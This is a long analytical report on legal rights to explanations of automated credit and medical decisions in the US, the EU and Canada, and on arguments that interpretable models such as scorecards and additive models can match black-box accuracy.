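The circular was guidance, so lenders' duties did not depend on it. The ECOA still requires specific reasons, Regulation B requires the principal ones, and the official interpretations call for factors the lender actually used. The regulator's explicit statement that lenders must be able to validate a post-hoc method is no longer in place. Skipping validation is still risky, because a letter with the wrong reasons breaks the rule however the lender produced it.

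The withdrawal may matter more in practice than in law. An applicant can sue under the ECOA, but without access to the model will struggle to prove that the reasons were wrong. Regulators can demand that access, but the bureau has announced that it will use its powers less. Its notice points out that state authorities and other federal agencies have overlapping powers, so they could still enforce the law.

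The CFPB published a rule amending Regulation B in April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The bureau's summary, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists the rule's subjects as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and does not include refusal letters.

The amendment does affect what applicants can do with a letter. An applicant might learn from an accurate letter that their postcode counted against them, and argue that this puts applicants of one race at a disadvantage. This is a disparate impact claim, which argues that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, a critical account from a consumer law group, the CFPB now takes the position that the ECOA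 does not cover such claims. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree.

### The principles "actually applied"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. They can also contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. The words "right to obtain an explanation" appear only in a recital, which is part of the preamble and not binding in itself. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes the intense academic debate that followed over whether a right to an explanation existed.

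In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just because the lender sends the refusal.

The more important case for explainers is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

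A surrogate is a weak explanation under this judgment because the agency did not apply the surrogate's rules to the customer. Those rules may differ from the principles the agency's model applied, even if both reach the same result. But the Court also requires a short, intelligible account, which makes some simplification unavoidable. A court might accept a surrogate as a summary if the agency could show that it was faithful, since the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. A high fidelity score would not be enough to show this, as ProPublica's model of COMPAS illustrated.

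The Court also suggested that a national court might accept information about how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the agency could tell the customer that they would have passed with two fewer late payments, and anyone with the model could confirm this by running it once. The suggestion does not make every counterfactual sufficient. The customer learns little about the procedure from one favourable change if a dozen others would have worked as well.

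An agency cannot refuse the request just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Disclosure to an authority may be more useful for checking an explanation than disclosure to the customer, because the authority could commission an expert to run the model.

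The judgment requires more detail about the individual case than some national courts had. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites a 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam appeal court held that a company had to disclose only the weights its system gave to factors across all cases. Such weights could be accurate and still mislead a particular applicant. In Górski's example, a model gives half its weight to income in general but refuses one person because of their credit history.

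### New European rights in credit and beyond

Two newer EU laws cover decisions in which people as well as machines take part. The table compares their wording with the GDPR's.

| Right | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and about the significance and expected consequences | 25 May 2018 |
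| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the Act as first passed |

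The consumer credit directive matters most to borrowers. Its explanation requirement applies when a credit assessment involves automated processing, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the model's output. Each country implements the directive through its own law, so details may differ. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

The directive does not define "logic", and Górski lists the readings a bank might choose, from a bare statement that it used AI to the full mathematical formula. Because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to interpreting it. If courts follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a bank will have to explain the logic of the assessment it made, not just the logic of a surrogate model.

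The directive also lets the borrower express their point of view and ask the bank to review both the assessment and the decision. An employee who has only a list of SHAP scores cannot review much. They would need the borrower's data, a way to correct it and a way to rerun the model. A bank with these tools could also use them to check its explanations before sending them.

Article 86 of the AI Act has a broader subject but is vaguer. A bank might comply by saying that an employee relied mainly on a credit score, and that the main elements of the refusal were the low score and a short employment record. That explanation could be true without including anything about how the model produced the score. If a court decides that the "main elements" include the factors behind the score, a surrogate will have the same problem as under the GDPR.

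The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides the right there. This conclusion is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans, but it seems too broad because the directive does not cover mortgages.

Most patients will not be able to use Article 86 either. It covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk under a different part of the Act, through the rules on medical devices. A patient whose X-ray a model misread would usually have to rely on other law.

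The right's start date is also uncertain. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the EU institutions reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 to postpone the Annex III high-risk obligations to December 2027, but had not yet formally adopted it. Article 86 is outside the chapter on those obligations, so a borrower could argue that the article's original start date of 2 August 2026 still holds. A bank could reply that nobody can enforce a right about high-risk systems while the rules that classify them are postponed. People therefore may not be able to rely on the article before December 2027.

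European data protection authorities have also issued non-binding guidelines on what to tell people about automated decisions. The guidelines recommend that an organisation describe the categories of data it uses, why those categories are relevant, how it built the profile and how it uses the profile in the decision. An organisation could write most of this once for everybody, and none of it requires an explainer. The guidelines came before the Court's judgment, so following them may no longer be enough if someone asks about the principles applied to their own data.

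### What lawyers made of the tools

State and colleagues showed legal experts on the GDPR the output of common explainers. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six people. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of refusals by a random forest, which classified 81.5% of test cases correctly. Every expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: SHAP scores for the customer, counterfactual examples from the program DiCE, and a pair of rules from the program LORE, one for the actual decision and one for a different outcome.

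The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not identify any method that satisfied the GDPR. The experts tended to judge an explanation by whether it would help customers exercise their rights, which is a different standard from faithfulness. The researchers had assumed that the explanations were truthful, so even a perfectly faithful explanation could have disappointed the experts.

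The model had wrongly classed the customer as high-risk in one of the two cases and was right in the other. State and colleagues combined the experts' answers because they differed little between the cases and there were few participants. A study of nine people is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits the earlier argument that an explanation gives little evidence that a refusal was wrong.

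Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) systematically review what they call the "law-XAI translation gap" in the EU's right to explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to bridge such a gap for the AI Act. A legal expert on the team sorted the Act's duties by features such as who receives the explanation and whether it concerns a single output. The team then decided whether each duty makes properties such as faithfulness and robustness mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and compared the methods with those requirements. Checking methods against each duty is more useful than asking whether SHAP is "compliant", because the same chart might help an engineer meet one duty without giving a customer the explanation that another requires.

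Górski doubts that better explainers would solve the problem, and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" that does not help consumers. People expect a judge to justify a decision with the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them to the result, and do not ask for a record of the neurons that fired while the judge was thinking. A Polish court that relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski wants to hold a bank that relies on a credit score to a similar standard.

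The comparison with court judgments is quite persuasive, since a borrower can dispute the statement "your income does not cover the repayments" without knowing anything about the model. But an appeal court can overturn a judgment whose stated reasons fail, whereas a bank may keep its refusal and write new reasons. Regulation B would not allow a US lender to give a justification based on income, however sensible, if the model had scored other factors instead. A justification is safe only if the bank also shows that it matches the factors the model used, or agrees to reverse the refusal if the borrower disproves the justification.

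Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications from a borrower's data and an explainer's output, with logical rules to guard against invented claims. Such rules would matter because some of the language models that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested often described factors that favoured a person as counting against that person.

*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to explanation mislead people because legal and machine reasoning do not match. That may be true of a right to the full reasoning behind a decision, but it is less convincing for a US refusal letter, because a model uses identifiable inputs and a lender can test which of them changed the score.

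### Canada's rules for banks and insurers

A bank's supervisor may demand evidence about a model that customers never see. In September 2025, Canada's banking and insurance regulator, OSFI, published the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies, and applies to AI as well as older statistical models. The guideline sets out OSFI's expectations and is not a statute, but OSFI is likely to act against an institution that ignores it.

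OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, have suitably independent people review the model, and monitor it in use. It expects stricter controls for riskier models. The guideline does not prescribe an explanation method, so it neither requires nor forbids a surrogate.

The guideline's definition of a model includes any application of statistical techniques that processes input data to generate results. A surrogate or a SHAP program appears to fit that definition. If so, a bank that uses an explainer for important decisions should review the explainer as well as the credit model, and record the explainer's assumptions and limits. That would come close to the validation the CFPB asked for in 2022. The reviewers and OSFI would see the results, but the guideline would give a refused customer no right to see them.

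### Explanations as evidence in court

US courts can already exclude unreliable expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that offers an expert must show that the testimony would help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. The rule does not directly cover a machine's output that a party submits without an expert.

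The federal judiciary proposed Rule 707 to close that gap and took comments on it from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule would require machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards of Rule 702 if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule is not in force, and under the timetable for federal rules it could not take effect before December 2027.

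Rule 707 would not require an explanation. A party could try to show that a model is reliable by testing it on cases similar to the one in court. The draft committee note directs judges to consider such validation and whether the training data represent the relevant population. Babic and Ghassemi want the same kinds of evidence for medical AI.

A party that submits an explanation as evidence would also need to show that it is reliable, because the explanation is itself a machine's output. Suppose a refused borrower's lawyer offers a SHAP chart to prove that a lender used the borrower's postcode. The lawyer would have to show that SHAP reliably detects whether this model uses an input, and the lender's expert could run another explainer and get a different ranking of the inputs. A judge would have good reason to exclude a conditional SHAP score, because it can be large for an input the model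 ignores.

Courts do not always require disclosure of how a model works. Górski cites *Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, in which the court accepted a secret risk score because the sentence had a separate rationale. That reasoning holds only if the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which is difficult for a defendant to disprove.

In the postcode dispute, the court could order the lender to rerun the same version of the model with only the postcode changed. The result would show whether the postcode affected that refusal. Both sides could then avoid arguing about SHAP, and the lender could hardly object that the test only approximated its model, because the test would run the model itself.

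## Using an interpretable model instead

If a lender decides by a short list of rules, anyone can read the rules that produced a refusal, so the lender does not need to argue about SHAP. Rudin's case against explainers includes this argument for interpretable models. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the model's actual computation. Where such a model is as accurate as a black-box model, there is no need for a second model to explain the decisions.

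Rudin has suggested two ways to turn this into policy. The stronger would forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

This argument is stronger than Rudin's objection that nobody can trust an explainer with 90% fidelity. An interpretable model still needs clinical validation, since a readable rule can be wrong. The argument also depends on accuracy, because a readable model that misses more cases of pneumonia would harm patients. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often interpretable models are as accurate as black-box ones.

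### A seizure score worked out by hand

*Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* explains that most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions. Staff therefore need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to find them. Long recordings are expensive, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* points out that where equipment is scarce, monitoring some patients for longer may leave others unmonitored. Doctors therefore want to use a first recording to estimate which patients are likely to have a seizure.

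The 2HELPS2B score does this with six items, which *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes as the patient's seizure history and five EEG patterns. Struck and colleagues published the score in *JAMA Neurology* in 2017, with these points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Any rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 |
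| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| Extra features that make a pattern look more like a seizure | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Very brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The total gives the estimated risk of a seizure:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − total)).

A total of 0 points means a risk of about 5%, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27% and 3 means 50%. A patient who has had a seizure before and has repeating discharges on one side of the brain, at more than two per second, scores 3 points, for a risk of 50%. If the discharges were slower, the patient would score 2 points, for a risk of 27%. The doctor can work out this counterfactual in seconds, and it describes the model's behavior exactly.

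The points look like something a committee of neurologists might have agreed on, but a machine-learning program called RiskSLIM chose them. It searches for whole-number points that minimise

(average prediction loss) + λ × (number of items with nonzero points),

where λ is the price of adding an item. Rudin says that rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression tends to give less accurate scores. The direct search is computationally hard, which is one reason why developers may prefer to train a black-box model and add an explainer.

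A doctor can also see what the score leaves out. For example, it has no item for a sedative given an hour ago, so a doctor who thinks the drug matters knows that the 50% doesn't account for it. But an expert must turn hours of wavy lines into six answers before the score can be calculated. Recognising the patterns is much of the work, and the score does not show how the expert did it.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

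In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described what he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models that come close to the best one. *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes it as

*R* = {*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + ε},

where *F* is the class of models under consideration, *L* is the error, *f** is the best model and ε is how much extra error is acceptable.

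Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it often contains at least one interpretable model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this holds. A good but complicated model may be surrounded by slightly altered versions that are nearly as accurate. If every complicated model has a simple one close to it, a large enough neighbourhood of these versions must include a simple model. For example, four flat steps might replace a wavy curve relating age to risk while changing very few predictions.

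Noise in the outcomes makes it easier for a simple model to match a complicated one. Suppose an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying a loan, with the rest depending on events nobody can foresee. A complicated model estimates the chance at 76% and a simple one at 70%. Both approve the loan, and both will be wrong a quarter of the time for applicants like this. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise also leads analysts to restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model, because it makes complicated ones do worse on new data, and that a larger fraction of these simpler models are close to the best.

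Some evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes comes from credit scoring. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Fair Isaac, now called FICO, later released data for a competition to explain black-box models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows a single decision tree that classifies about 72% of those cases correctly, an accuracy comparable to that of the best black-box models.

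According to the argument, an accurate simple model is likely to exist under certain conditions, but it isn't guaranteed for a particular hospital or lender. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a useful rule of thumb that if you try many different algorithms and they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

A bank that replaces its neural network with a rule list can explain its new refusals faithfully, but it can't use the rule list to explain why the network refused earlier applicants, because even equally accurate models can refuse different people.

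### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate rule-based system had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

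The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Using this pattern to send asthmatics home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they did not know what else might need correcting, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

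Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

*g*(*E*[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted risk and *g* converts it to a scale on which effects can be added. Each *fⱼ* is a curve that the program learns from the data, so risk can, for example, stay flat until age 50 and then climb. The last sum covers selected pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A doctor can look at every curve and a coloured grid for every pair.

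The model learned from the records of 9,847 patients and had 56 terms. One term again showed asthma lowering risk, and an expert can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Two other terms looked suspicious because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients.

Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because the asthma pattern holds in those records too. Removing the pattern could even make the model look slightly less accurate. Being able to inspect the model is therefore an advantage over relying on that kind of validation alone, though a trial that followed patients after the model's advice might have revealed the danger.

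An explainer might also have caught this error, since a developer could add asthma to a patient's record and see the neural network's risk estimate fall. The additive model's advantage is that someone can check all 56 terms without first suspecting any of them. They still need to know enough medicine to notice when a curve looks wrong, and deleting the asthma term doesn't show the true risk for an untreated asthmatic. Some of asthma's effect might remain in the curve for chronic lung disease.

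### Accuracy on tables of data

The newest large comparison on loans is less favourable to simple models than the credit examples above. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan data sets. It compared them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3, a large neural network that its developers had already trained on many other tables, did best. It beat logistic regression on all 14 data sets and CatBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees, on 13.

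The table compares the average results with those from Caruana and colleagues, who also predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days.

| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model with pairs | Best black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, 14 data sets | 0.715 | Not tested | 0.764 |
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.858 | About 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |

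On both medical tasks, logistic regression was clearly worse and the additive model made up nearly all the difference. These figures don't show whether it would do the same for loans, but the spread of the loan results gives some reason for hope. CatBoost and 13 of the 15 neural networks trained on each data set separately scored between 0.736 and 0.750. By Rudin's rule of thumb, such similar scores suggest that a simpler model could match them, though matching TabPFN-3 would be harder.

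Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems and could not. Loan default is a noisy problem, so the new results count against the claim that they could not. The improvement is small, however, since TabPFN-3's average lead over CatBoost was only 0.015. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on every data set, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A lender can correct this with an extra calibration step, but a lender that skipped this step would underestimate its losses.

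*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 data sets from many fields, included an additive model, the explainable boosting machine. Its "improvability" score measures the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if an analyst switched to the best method for each data set. After tuning, the score was 31.4% for linear models, 15.0% for the explainable boosting machine and 7.8% for CatBoost. The additive model therefore closed most of the gap between linear models and CatBoost.

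The leading models have improved since then. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) rank their own pretrained network only 11th of 99 methods on the same benchmark, although it beats TabPFN-3. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) has begun to find recognisable structure inside networks of this type, but calls the way they process data opaque.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. For example, the same dose may be too high for a light patient and too low for a heavy one. An additive model can capture this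 with a term that combines dose and weight, but terms for pairs of inputs may not be enough if the right dose also depends on kidney function.

A lender or hospital therefore has to run the comparison on its own data, and trying one interpretable method isn't enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for classification. Methods that searched for especially compact models also took much longer to train. The extra training time is easy to justify for a model that will decide thousands of loans.

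### Networks that compare examples or name concepts

A scorecard can't add up the unnamed pixels of an X-ray, so researchers have instead tried to build networks with a readable final step.

A prototype network compares parts of an image with examples it has learned. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *This Looks Like That* (2019) and demonstrated it on photographs of birds.

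1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers for each cell.
2. The network compares every cell with stored prototypes, each of which comes from a patch of a training photograph.
3. It records the highest similarity for each prototype.
4. It multiplies the similarities by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

A birdwatcher can see that the network chose a species because the bird's head resembled a stored head and its wing resembled a stored wing. The network computes its score from these similarities, unlike the sentences that a second network wrote about the birds. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes such networks as equally accurate as unconstrained ones, but in the original bird results their accuracy was up to 3.5 percentage points lower, depending on the underlying network.

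Steps 3 and 4 are readable, but step 1 is still a deep network. It determines what counts as similar, and two patches that look alike to a person might match because of their colour, texture or lighting. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that image compression that people would barely notice could change the similarities considerably. Each cell can also contain information from well outside the patch that the birdwatcher sees.

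A concept bottleneck network first predicts named concepts, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. It estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and uses them to grade the severity of the disease. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see the new grade, which a heat map does not allow.

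How the network gets from pixels to "bone spurs" remains hidden. The concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call leakage. If the network outputs 0.81 for bone spurs on images from one scanner and 0.80 on images from another, the final step can use the difference to identify the scanner. Training the two steps separately, or allowing only yes or no for each concept, limits leakage but may reduce accuracy.

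The comparisons on medical images are encouraging, but this report includes only a few. MedicalPatchNet (2025), which classifies each patch of a chest X-ray separately and averages the results, had an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. Its map shows exactly how much each patch contributed, though the calculation within a patch is as opaque as in a standard network. On the knee X-rays, the concept network's typical error was 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. It did worse than a standard network on birds, misclassifying about 20% of photographs compared with 17.5%. Ten features that doctors already use to grade knees probably leave out less useful information than a list of feather colours does.

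### Raw images, text and general-purpose models

Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. The Rashomon argument is one possible explanation. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the label contains almost no noise, and a simple model is less likely to do as well as a complex one. Medicine has both noisy and nearly noise-free labels. A doctor can be almost certain whether an X-ray shows a pacemaker, but not whether the patient will be alive in a year. A hospital might therefore use a deep network to detect findings and a scorecard to estimate the patient's risk from them.

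The same division could work for text. A hospital deciding who needs a follow-up scan could use a language model to extract ten yes-or-no facts from each patient's notes and a scorecard to add them up. A nurse could check each fact against the notes without knowing how the language model found it. But if the model missed a sentence about a previous cancer, the nurse would catch the error only by reading the notes.

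A general-purpose language model is much harder to replace with an interpretable one. The Rashomon argument starts from one outcome and one measure of error, but the same language model may summarise records, answer a doctor's questions and draft letters, which no short set of rules could do. The case for interpretable models applies when an organisation uses a language model to make one well-defined decision repeatedly. It is little help to a doctor who asks an unusual question and wants to know where the answer came from.

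### Secret models in the courtroom

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin apply the argument to criminal justice in *The Right to a Glass Box* (*Cornell Law Review*, 2024). They argue that judges have tolerated secret or incomprehensible AI partly in the mistaken belief that it is more accurate. Criminal records contain many errors, which lawyers can find more easily if they can see how a model uses the data. Because defendants have so much to lose, Garrett and Rudin would require the government to justify using any AI that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot fully understand.

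A rule list that Rudin presented in 2018 had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for any man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. So it predicts the arrest of a 19-year-old man with no record. Being readable doesn't make the list any fairer, but it lets a defence lawyer see the rule and object that the court is holding the defendant's age and sex against him.

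Simple models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS can involve more than 130 items. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each item, independently of the others, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. With three items, the figure would be about 3%.

Garrett and Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for predicting rearrest, where the outcomes are noisy and the inputs are a few facts about a person. It is weaker for face recognition, which they also discuss, because deep networks are clearly more accurate on images. A court may then have to rely on tests of how often the system is wrong and on a person who compares the two faces.

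Companies have a financial reason to resist interpretable models. Rudin sees no clear way to make money by licensing three rules that anyone can copy, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. Vendors also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that if a score measures the right things, people who try to raise their score will improve the things it measures. This argument holds when applicants pay off debts, but it is weaker when they learn that moving a balance between two cards for a week adds ten points.

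### People misuse simple models too

Using an interpretable model does not guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. Those who saw a small, clear model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it significantly more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them.

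The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so a neurologist using 2HELPS2B might do better. But trained users can still misuse a score in another way. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges receive a points-based score and the law recommends release without a cash payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.
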